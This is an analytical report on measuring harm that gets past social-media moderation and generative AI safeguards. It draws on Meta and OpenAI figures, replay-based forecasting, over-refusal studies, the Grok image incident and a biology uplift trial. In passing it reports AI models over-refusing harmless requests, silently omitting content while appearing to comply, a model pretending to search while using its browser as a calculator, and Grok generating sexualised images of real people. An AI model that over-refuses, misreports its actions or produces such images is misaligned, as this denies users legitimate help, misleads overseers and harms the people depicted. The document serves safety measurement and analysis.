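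A better test would use the same harmful words in every version. Researchers could show people a passage that encourages self-harm and tell each randomly assigned group that it was either a post Instagram had failed to remove, a post Instagram had recommended, or a chatbot's reply. They could also vary whether the chatbot's user had asked for it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a suitable question, asking participants to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible for a harm. If people blamed the company more for the chatbot's reply than for the recommended post, a likely reason would be that the chatbot wrote the passage. If they blamed the company equally for both, the difference between writing harmful content and choosing to show it would matter less to the public than it does in law.

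## How much harm gets past feed moderation

Meta and YouTube estimate how often harmful posts appear in feeds by sampling what users see. They put most kinds of rule-breaking content at a small fraction of 1% of views. Yet in a 2021 Instagram survey, about one in five users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen nudity or sexual images they didn't want to see. Both figures can be accurate, because the first is a share of views and the second is a share of people.

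### Sampling views

Platforms usually report prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of rule-breaking content:

prevalence = views of rule-breaking content ÷ views of all content

The formula counts views instead of posts because a post that nobody sees harms no reader, while a single post can reach a million people. Facebook (2019) compared the measure to the concentration of a pollutant in the air.

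No company can check every view, so reviewers label a sample. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube does this to estimate its violative view rate, a version of prevalence that leaves out spam. Violations are rare, so the sample has to be large. Pinterest gives the example of 10 violating views in a sample of 100,000, a prevalence of 0.01%. With so few violations, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.005% to 0.018%.

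A sample may also contain no violations of a particular rule. A common rule of thumb then sets the upper limit on prevalence at 3 divided by the number of views checked, so finding no violations in 6,000 views shows only that prevalence is probably below 0.05%. In past reports, Meta said it had found too few views of violating suicide and self-harm content to estimate prevalence precisely, and gave an upper limit of 0.05%.

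### The companies' figures

The table shows prevalence for three kinds of violation. Most of the 2026 figures come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The others come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) and, for bullying on Instagram, from Meta (2022).

| Violation | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic content | 0.20–0.21% (Q2 2026) | 0.14–0.15% (Q2 2026) |
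| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.07–0.08% (Q2 2026) | 0.09–0.11% (Q4 2025) |
| Bullying and harassment | 0.07–0.08% (Q1 2025) | 0.04–0.05% (2022) |

In the first half of 2026, graphic violence rose by about a third on Facebook and by half on Instagram, which Meta attributed to real-world events. Nudity on Facebook fell by more than a quarter after the company began using large language models to find posts its older systems missed.

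These categories leave out a good deal. Meta reports how much content it acts on in about 16 policy areas but gives the prevalence of violating content on Facebook for only five, according to *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, an independent dataset built from the company's figures.

YouTube reports a single violative view rate for all its rules except those on spam. *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* put it at 0.16–0.18% in late 2020, more than 70% lower than three years earlier. That figure is old, and a combined rate can't be compared with Meta's rate for a single kind of violation. Google commissioned the consultancy Analysis Group to review YouTube's sampling. Even if the sampling gives reviewers a fair selection of views, they may still apply the rules badly.

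### What a small percentage means for one person

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that prevalence is 0.05% and a person sees 300 items a day. In a week they see 2,100 items, of which the number breaking the rules is on average:

300 × 7 × 0.0005 = 1.05

If every view carried the same independent risk, the chance of seeing at least one violation in the week would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^2,100 ≈ 0.65

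So about 65% of such users would see at least one violation, though 99.95% of views broke no rule. At the rate Meta reported for graphic violence on Facebook in mid-2026, the same user would see about four violations of that rule a week.

Actual exposure varies much more from person to person. A recommender system shows people more of what they have watched before, so someone who lingers on posts about self-harm will probably see more of them. Molly Russell, the London teenager whose death led Instagram to ban graphic images of self-harm, is an extreme case. Her inquest heard that she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 pieces of content on Instagram in her last six months, and that about 2,100 of them (13%) concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. That share shows how far one person's Instagram can be from the average, though it isn't a prevalence figure, because it leaves out posts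 she only looked at and includes many that broke no rule.

The earlier example changes a lot if prevalence stays at 0.05% but a tenth of users receive four-fifths of the violating views. Those users would each see about eight violations a week. The other nine-tenths would average one a month, and only about 29% of all users would see any in a given week. A company that reports only prevalence would publish the same 0.05% in both cases.

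Exposure is uneven across posts too. Google's *Transparency Report* shows that in one recent quarter, 54.9% of the videos YouTube removed had no views, while 1.3% had more than 10,000. A moderation system can therefore catch most bad videos early and still let a few reach a large audience.

### What Instagram's users reported

Instagram already had a survey about experiences that broke its rules. In June and July 2021, it ran a broader one, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), which asked about problems that users had raised through any of its feedback channels. The slides on the survey (Instagram, 2024) became public when the company's opponents in litigation over child safety filed them as a court exhibit.

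More results appeared in the Wall Street Journal's *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023) and in a deposition by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, which a court unsealed in February 2026. Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026) and Malwarebytes' *Instagram flagged explicit messages to minors in 2018* (2026) covered the deposition.

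| Experience on Instagram | Age group | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Saw hostility towards someone over race, religion or identity | Under 16 | 26% |
| Saw unwanted nudity or sexual images | 13–15 | 19% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | Under 16 | 13% |
| Saw someone harm themselves or threaten to | 13–15 | 8.4% |

The figures for hostility, sexual advances and self-harm cover a single week. More than a fifth of under-16s also said they had felt worse about themselves after looking at other people's posts.

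Much of the apparent gap between these numbers and a prevalence of a few hundredths of 1% arises because teenagers see so many posts in a week. If they saw 300 items a day and the risk were evenly spread, a prevalence of 0.004% would be enough for 8.4% of them to see a self-harm post in a week, and about 0.014% would be enough for 26% to see hostility. Both prevalences are lower than any figure in Meta's table. Uneven exposure would raise the prevalence needed, perhaps several times over, but the survey alone doesn't show that the company's samples were wrong.

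Even so, users and companies often count different events. A teenager who saw somebody threaten self-harm may have been watching a live video that Meta deliberately left running so that viewers could get help. Unwanted advances often come in private messages, which a sample of feed views would miss. And a 14-year-old can feel worse about her body after looking at a friend's holiday photos, even though they break no rules.

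Bullying shows the problem most clearly. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that its prevalence figure for bullying covers only what a reviewer can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context. A comment reading "nice shoes" could be a compliment or the latest insult in a month-long campaign that everyone in the class understands. The figure would leave out such an insult, even though the victim would count it as bullying.

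Meta objects to the survey, and some of its objections are reasonable. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the survey did not define unwanted advances precisely. He also said, according to Shepparton News, that the figure for explicit images came from what users reported, not from a review of posts. The company also revised its first results downwards. Mosseri called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". Teenagers can misremember when they saw something, and those with bad experiences may be more willing to answer.

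But reviewing posts can't show whether a post upset someone. According to the Journal's article, Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned to advise Instagram, said managers who had built careers on lowering prevalence did not welcome evidence that this approach wasn't working. Stone replied in *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* that Meta used both kinds of measurement and saw no conflict between them.

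### Surveys outside the companies

Regulators find high rates too. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, reported in 2024 that 62% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had encountered online harm in the previous four weeks. Australia's regulator, eSafety, reported in 2025 that about seven in ten children aged 10 to 15 had at some time come across content associated with harm, such as hateful or violent material.

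Neither figure measures what gets past a particular company's moderation. Ofcom asked about the whole internet, including games and messaging apps, and the Australian children could report something from years before. The wording and the period covered can change such results considerably. In the CDC's 2021 survey of US high-school students, 17.8% of girls and 9.7% of boys reported being bullied electronically in the past year. The Pew Research Center (2022) instead asked US teenagers whether they had ever had each of several specific experiences. It found that 22% had been the subject of false rumours online, 17% had received explicit images they hadn't asked for and 10% had faced physical threats.

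Surveys of this kind are better for tracking one question over several years than for checking a prevalence figure. To check a figure, researchers could ask a sample of teenagers to record their feeds for a week and mark what upset them, then have reviewers label the same posts under the platform's rules. This would show how much of the distress came from posts that moderation missed and how much came from posts the rules allow.

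### After Meta loosened its rules

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer moderation mistakes. It relaxed its rules on hateful conduct, ended its US fact-checking programme, and reserved proactive enforcement for illegal content and the most serious violations. It would act on less serious violations only after a user reported them. It also raised the level of confidence its software needed before removing content.

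These changes should have let more harmful content through, but Meta's first report afterwards found little change in most areas. Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Graphic violence rose more, and apart from a fall in late 2025 it went on rising:

| Quarter | Graphic violence on Facebook | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
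| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New training and procedures for reviewers, which affected labelling |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the real world |

In between, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed a further rise to Meta's changes to reduce mistakes. By mid-2026 prevalence had tripled, from about 1.4 violating items a week to 4.3 for the person who sees 300 items a day. The loosening clearly contributed, by Meta's own account. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed much of the jump to labelling, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the tripling was a real increase in the violence users saw.

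Meta estimated that in December 2024 one or two of every ten removals may have been wrong. It said it had halved mistakes in the US by the end of March 2025 and cut them by more than 75% by the summer. It then began to publish worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that are correct. In the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

The number of mistakes can fall sharply while accuracy improves much less. Suppose a company removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, then becomes more cautious and removes 500, 50 of them wrongly. Mistakes fall by two-thirds, but the share of removals that are wrong falls only from 15% to 10%, and the company now removes 450 harmful posts instead of 850. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, similarly argued that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations.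 Fewer wrongful removals still matter to people like the two Instagram users whose posts about eating disorders Meta wrongly took down.

Meta also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything users produced in the third quarter of 2025. Since users produced hundreds of billions of items, that limit would allow at least 100 million mistakes. Meta acknowledges that its precision measure covers most but not all enforcement actions, and that the people who label its samples sometimes err.

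A deeper problem with comparing prevalence before and after January 2025 is that the rules defining a violation changed. When a company permits an insult that it used to forbid, views of that insult stop counting as violations. Users could see twice as many such insults while prevalence stayed flat or fell. Tightening the rules can have the opposite effect. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that YouTube's violative view rate rose slightly after it tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, though the videos themselves need not have changed. Meta could solve this problem by having reviewers label one sample from 2024 and one from 2026 under both the old rules and the new ones. Instead, it is starting to use AI in measuring prevalence, which may make the figures more precise but will make them harder to compare with earlier ones.

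An outside study suggests that some people did see much more abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that often criticises Meta, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the changes, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives the counts:

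| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | more than 30,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 |

Meta's reply that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not risen in 2025 doesn't refute the study, because abuse of 100 politicians could quadruple without changing an average over everything people see on Facebook. If the three categories don't overlap, they make up about 1.3% of the comments studied, many times the prevalence of bullying on Facebook as a whole. But the counts don't show that the new rules caused the increase. A new president took office that January, and if politicians received many more comments of every kind, abuse would have grown even under the old rules.

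### Harm from the ranking itself

A feed with no forbidden posts could still keep a teenager scrolling until three in the morning. Prevalence can't measure this harm, because every video she watches may be within the rules. The harm comes from how the recommender system orders the videos and how hard the app makes it to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google over a claim of this kind.

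Some of the best evidence on compulsive use comes from an experiment that the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song published in 2022. They paid some American smartphone users to cut down and gave others a tool for limiting their own screen time. People used the limits even though nobody paid them to, and those who had been paid kept using their phones less after the payments stopped. The economists estimated from these results that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. The estimate depends on their model of habit, and it measures use that people would rather avoid, whether or not it damages their health.

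In experiments on social media and mental health, researchers usually pay people to leave a platform. The largest experiment, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), covered about 35,000 American users of Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election. Some deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and a control group did so for one week. Those who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who left Instagram improved by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

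That benefit is small, but it might be larger for teenagers, who weren't included in the study. An exploratory analysis found that women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect. The estimate may also be too low because the control group had taken a week off too, and many people who left one app spent more time on others. But it could be too high if the weeks before an election are an unusually good time to avoid Facebook.

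Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) studied what happens when a whole community joins Facebook by comparing American colleges that got it at different times from 2004. Experiments that pay one person to leave while their friends stay can't show this. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. They suggested that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers. Facebook spread through the colleges mostly before the News Feed existed, so a ranked feed can hardly have caused that decline.

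Researchers disagree about what the experiments show. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 of them in 2024 and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who argue that social media has harmed a generation of teenagers, objected that Ferguson had mixed breaks of a day with breaks of several weeks. Heavy users may go through withdrawal in the first few days without an app and feel better later. This is a fair criticism of the average, but sorting studies by length of break after seeing their results makes it easier to find the pattern you expect.

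Meta notes that the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 with major depressive episodes fell from about 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, while their use of social media held steady or rose. This counts against the idea that social media is the main cause of teenage depression. It is weak evidence against a smaller effect, because 2021 was a pandemic year and many other things improved afterwards. People who blame social media for the rise in depression during the 2010s have the same problem, since other things changed in those years too.

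None of these studies separates ranking from the rest of social media. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) came closer by giving Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the apps, which suggests that ranking keeps people scrolling. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their political attitudes barely changed. Critics later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its usual ranking during the election, so the comparison may not apply to normal times.

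Switching off a feed's ranking algorithm may also fail to undo its earlier effects. In a 2023 experiment on X, published by Germain Gauthier and colleagues in 2026, users who switched from a chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on some issues. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change in opinion. One reason may be that the ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, whose posts still appeared in their chronological feed.

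Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed how posts were ranked instead. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, about 1,250 X users installed a browser extension that moved posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms up or down their feeds. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect is modest and may not last. But most of these posts would have been within X's rules, so even perfect enforcement would not have removed them.

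A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people. If leaving Instagram improved the mental health of one user in twenty by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, and did nothing for the others, the average improvement would be 0.04 standard deviations, almost exactly what Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues found. A tiny benefit for everyone would produce the same average. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to include teenagers and identify the users most likely to suffer before the experiment began.

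## How much harm gets past generative AI safeguards

An AI company could publish the share of its chatbot's replies that break its rules, which would be an equivalent of Meta's prevalence figures. No AI company routinely does so.

One practical reason is that reviewers would have to read long private conversations instead of single posts. Commercial chatbots also lack independent safety testing and incident reporting, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission.

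Outsiders can still attempt an estimate from two parts:

harmful replies = situations that need a safe response × safeguard failure rate

The safeguard failure rate is the share of those situations in which the model does not respond safely. OpenAI has published figures for both parts, but it measured them in incompatible ways.

### How often people need a safe response

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimates of how many people showed signs of distress in a week. The company had updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 clinicians, and it scored the old and new versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each type.

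| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Desired responses on hard tests, before and after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% → 91% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% → 92% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% → 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people and 0.07% is about 560,000. These figures count people in need, whether or not the safeguards failed them. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a plan to end their life is counted in the 1.2 million even if they get a kind reply and a helpline number. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service this large will have many users in danger.

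Even estimates of how many users need help are uncertain, because software has to find rare conversations among a vast number of ordinary ones. Suppose 1,000 of every million users are planning suicide, and a classifier detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 800 people correctly and 999 wrongly, so the company would report that 0.18% of users were planning suicide when the true share was 0.10%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

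OpenAI has not updated the shares since. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new figures on distress. If the share showing signs of suicidal planning had stayed the same, that would have been about 1.35 million people.

### Scores on hard tests

The model falls short in 9% of test conversations, but OpenAI picked those conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it says the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. So even if 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning, it doesn't follow that ChatGPT fails 9% of them, or 108,000 people a week.

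The difference could be large. Suppose that 5% of real conversations about suicide are as hard as the test cases, with a failure rate of 9%, and that the model fails in only 0.5% of the others. The overall failure rate would be:

(0.05 × 9%) + (0.95 × 0.5%) = 0.925%

At 0.5%, the number would be about 11,000 people a week, a tenth of the first estimate. Both the 5% and the 0.5% are invented, and OpenAI has published no data that could replace them.

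It did estimate how much the update had improved responses in real use. Responses that fell short of its standards became 65% less common in conversations about self-harm and about 80% less common in those showing emotional reliance. But it published only these reductions, not the rates before and after the update. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. With 1.2 million people in need, the first would leave 42,000 bad responses a week and the second 4,200.

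A response can also fall short of OpenAI's standards without doing harm, for instance by leaving out a helpline. Clinicians who rated the responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so experts disagree about some of the failures.

Later system cards report how often models produce prohibited content in hard cases. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). OpenAI ran these tests without the model's usual filters.

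| Type of content | GPT-5.5 failure rate | GPT-5.6 Sol failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Sexual content | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Hate and harassment | 0% | 1.8% |
| Gore | 20.0% | 29.2% |

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better on all its safety tests, according to OpenAI.

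Failure rates depend on the test as well as the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, gave GPT-5.5 a failure rate of 4.1% for self-harm. The July card, published less than three months later, gave 8.3% for a newer version of the same model. Users could not have known whether the model had become worse or OpenAI had measured it differently.

A company that reports only the failure rate per reply makes failures look rarer than they are for users. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 in long simulated conversations with difficult users and checked every reply. In the conversations about self-harm, 6.3% of replies broke OpenAI's rules, up from 2.3% for GPT-5.4. If the failures were spread evenly, a user who received ten replies would have a 48% chance of at least one bad one (1 − 0.937^10). Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure.

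Hard tests are also a poor guide to whether a new model will behave better in practice. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by at least half between one OpenAI model and the next. The hard tests correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of the 13, about as often as guessing would.

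### Replaying real conversations

The same researchers at OpenAI developed a method that comes much closer to measuring prevalence, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, delete the last reply and have the new model write another. An AI grader then checks each new reply against the rules. Because the conversations are typical, the share of replies that break the rules should be close to what users will get after the release. The method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 cases.

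OpenAI forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its rule on harassment, about 70 would contain prohibited sexual content, and about 20 would handle a mental health problem in a way its rules forbid. These forecasts don't account for the filters around the model, so fewer such replies should reach users. On a service that gives a billion replies a day, 20 of every 100,000 would still be 200,000 replies a day before filtering.

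The forecasts can't simply replace the missing failure rate. Dividing the 0.02% of replies that mishandle mental health by the 0.01% of messages that show signs of psychosis or mania would give an impossible failure rate of 200%. The two figures come from different models and months, and the rule on mental health replies probably covers many conversations that are not emergencies. To calculate a failure rate, OpenAI would have to count the messages that need careful handling and the replies that mishandle them in the same sample, using the same definitions.

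The forecasts also cannot yet be compared from one model to the next. In April, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 would break the harassment rule in 56 of every 100,000 replies, more than six times the July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI compared the two models by the same method, it found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from changes in how OpenAI made the estimate.

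Forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, but the worst was wrong by a factor of about 21. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

The sample also misses some of the conversations that matter most. It excludes users who don't let OpenAI train on their data and conversations in ChatGPT's Temporary Chat mode, which a person might well choose when discussing suicide. It also excludes conversations with file attachments and those in products that other businesses build on OpenAI's models, which may include companion apps with weaker instructions.

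The method can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a model gave dangerous weapons advice once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million would have only about a 10% chance of containing an example. A service with a hundred million conversations a day would give such advice ten times a day.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with about 1.8 using OpenAI's private data. That is too imprecise to compare two similar models on one kind of harm, but precise enough to detect if a company's published figure were ten times too low.

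### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused everything would have a failure rate of zero, so a failure rate means little unless we also know how often the model refuses harmless requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones. The smaller GPT-6 Luna does less well. OpenAI says some of Luna's high safety scores may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests, including legitimate ones.

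In biology, the trade-off is visible in an outside test. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, sent OpenAI's models a mixture of harmful and benign biology requests with safeguards switched on:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Benign requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra let through about half as many harmful requests as Sol, but it refused almost five times as many harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, the second difference would affect far more people. If 100 of every 100,000 biology requests were harmful, Astra would stop about 17 more of them than Sol but refuse about 3,700 more harmless requests, or roughly 220 for each additional harmful request stopped.

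Refusing some harmless requests may be justified to block help with a biological weapon. The share of harmless requests refused is probably lower in ordinary use than in tests, because test-makers tend to choose harmless requests that look suspicious. A student asking how cells divide is less likely to be refused. The harmful requests that got through may also have varied widely in how dangerous they were.

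OpenAI made a similar choice about hacking. It says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and that they can also hinder harmless users. Blocked users can retry the request on a less capable model.

The independent monitoring by Dai and colleagues gives a longer view of over-refusal. They asked only for Wikipedia text, so nearly all the refusals they recorded were mistakes. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Most of this drop came from GPT-5 objecting less often to long articles, which has little to do with safety. Length was a stated reason for 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both models would have refused a little over 1% of requests.

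Low average refusal rates also hid sharp changes on particular subjects. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles about abortion jumped from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% a week later. Because models can answer the same request differently, Dai and colleagues repeated several requests 100 times with GPT-4.1. It refused to reproduce the article "History of abortion" all 100 times and "Anti-abortion movements", which it had previously reproduced, 75 times. It never refused to reproduce an article on skilled workers.

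Texas was passing a law on abortion medication that week, but the researchers had no evidence that it influenced OpenAI. Their method also misses replies in which a model appears to comply but leaves things out without saying so, which newer models do more often. Because few people ask a chatbot to repeat an encyclopedia article, the rates are a better measure of change over time than of how often ordinary users are refused.

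### Emotional dependence

The failure rates above measure single replies, so they mostly miss harm that builds up over months. For example, a chatbot can follow every rule and still become the main relationship in a lonely person's life. Prevalence figures for social media similarly miss the harm of a feed that keeps a teenager awake.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied this kind of use together in *Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They used software to look for emotional content in more than 4 million conversations, surveyed over 4,000 users, and ran a 28-day trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT under different conditions, including by voice.

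In both the real conversations and the trial, very heavy users showed more signs of dependence. Heavy use may not have caused this, because people who already felt isolated may have talked to ChatGPT more. The effects of using voice were mixed, and varied with how people felt at the start and how long they spent talking.

A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. An average over all users therefore shows little about the people most at risk, just as Meta's prevalence figures showed little about what Molly Russell saw.

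Most reports of serious harm describe individual cases. JCOTS notes that the *New York Times* documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within a year, and families have sued over several deaths. Nobody knows what fraction of all such crises the newspaper found, or how many of the people involved would have become ill anyway. JCOTS found little evidence so far that particular design features cause harm across the population, but concluded that the worst cases justified legislation without waiting for more evidence.

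### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's then owner xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. xAI's safeguards were weak and Grok posted the edited pictures as public replies, so the harm was much easier to count.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million (65%) were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The *New York Times*, which counted only sexualised images of women, estimated that there were at least 1.8 million among 4.4 million images (41%) over nine days.

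The two totals differ largely because of what each includes. The Center counted pictures of people in swimwear and underwear as well as more explicit ones. It sampled images without the requests that produced them, so it could not tell how many showed people who had not consented, or how many of the original photographs were already sexualised. The estimate for children rests on about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. Guessing ages from pictures adds further error.

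Even the lower total is far outside the range of OpenAI's forecasts, though the percentages aren't comparable. Grok's figures leave out its ordinary text conversations and cover a craze in which many users wanted such images. They show what can happen when a model readily carries out a popular harmful request.

On 9 January 2026, X limited the feature to paying subscribers. A few days later it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after that announcement, they still got sexualised images in 45 of their first 55 attempts, even after telling it that the person in the photograph had not agreed.

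Both kinds of moderation failed in this incident. Grok's safeguards allowed it to make the images, and X's feed moderation left many of them up.

### AI-generated child abuse material

The number of child abuse reports linked to generative AI is a poor measure of how many abuse images AI makes, because it includes material that AI developers find in their training data. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports from American technology companies, received about 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the great majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it had collected to train its models.

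OpenAI's reports to the Center rose from fewer than 1,000 in the first half of 2024 to about 75,000 in the first half of 2025. The company reports users who upload or request abuse material, as well as any such material a model produces. The total can therefore include requests that ChatGPT refused, and better detection can raise it even when the safeguards are working well.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, comes closer to measuring actual harm because its analysts look at each item and confirm it is illegal. They found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. Some of that rise may come from where the analysts searched, but a change this large almost certainly reflects a real increase.

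Offenders often use freely available models that they have adapted for the purpose and run on their own computers, where no company can filter the requests. These videos therefore don't measure how often ChatGPT or Claude fails, and stronger safeguards on commercial chatbots would do little about material made this way.

### Help with biological weapons

Counting past incidents doesn't help much in assessing the risk of the most severe misuse, because a single success could be catastrophic. Researchers instead test whether a model would make someone more capable of causing harm. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt tasks similar to those needed to make a virus, using either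 AI models or the internet alone.

In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

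So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Four or five successes in each group are compatible with AI lowering the completion rate by about nine percentage points or raising it by about six, which would nearly double it. The trial's combined analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect on beginners, but it didn't test people with scientific training, who might make better use of the same advice.

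The trial measured how useful the models were, not how well their safeguards work. If a model can't help a beginner in the laboratory, a failed safeguard does little damage, but the same failure becomes more serious as models improve. Some people will also evade safeguards, and no developer has found a way to stop all of them.

The models in the trial are well over a year old. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 Sol as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level at which its policy requires extra safeguards. In SecureBio's test, some harmful requests still got past those safeguards. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size on what a beginner could do with the answers.

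## Whether distrust follows measured harm

To find out whether distrust follows harm, researchers would have to compare people's beliefs about harm with records of it. Psychologists made this comparison for causes of death in the 1970s.

### Judged and recorded deaths

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) compared Americans' estimates for 41 causes of death with official statistics. In one experiment, the researchers told participants that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate deaths from the other causes. The table shows some of the average estimates, calculated to limit the influence of extreme answers.

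| Cause of death | Recorded deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

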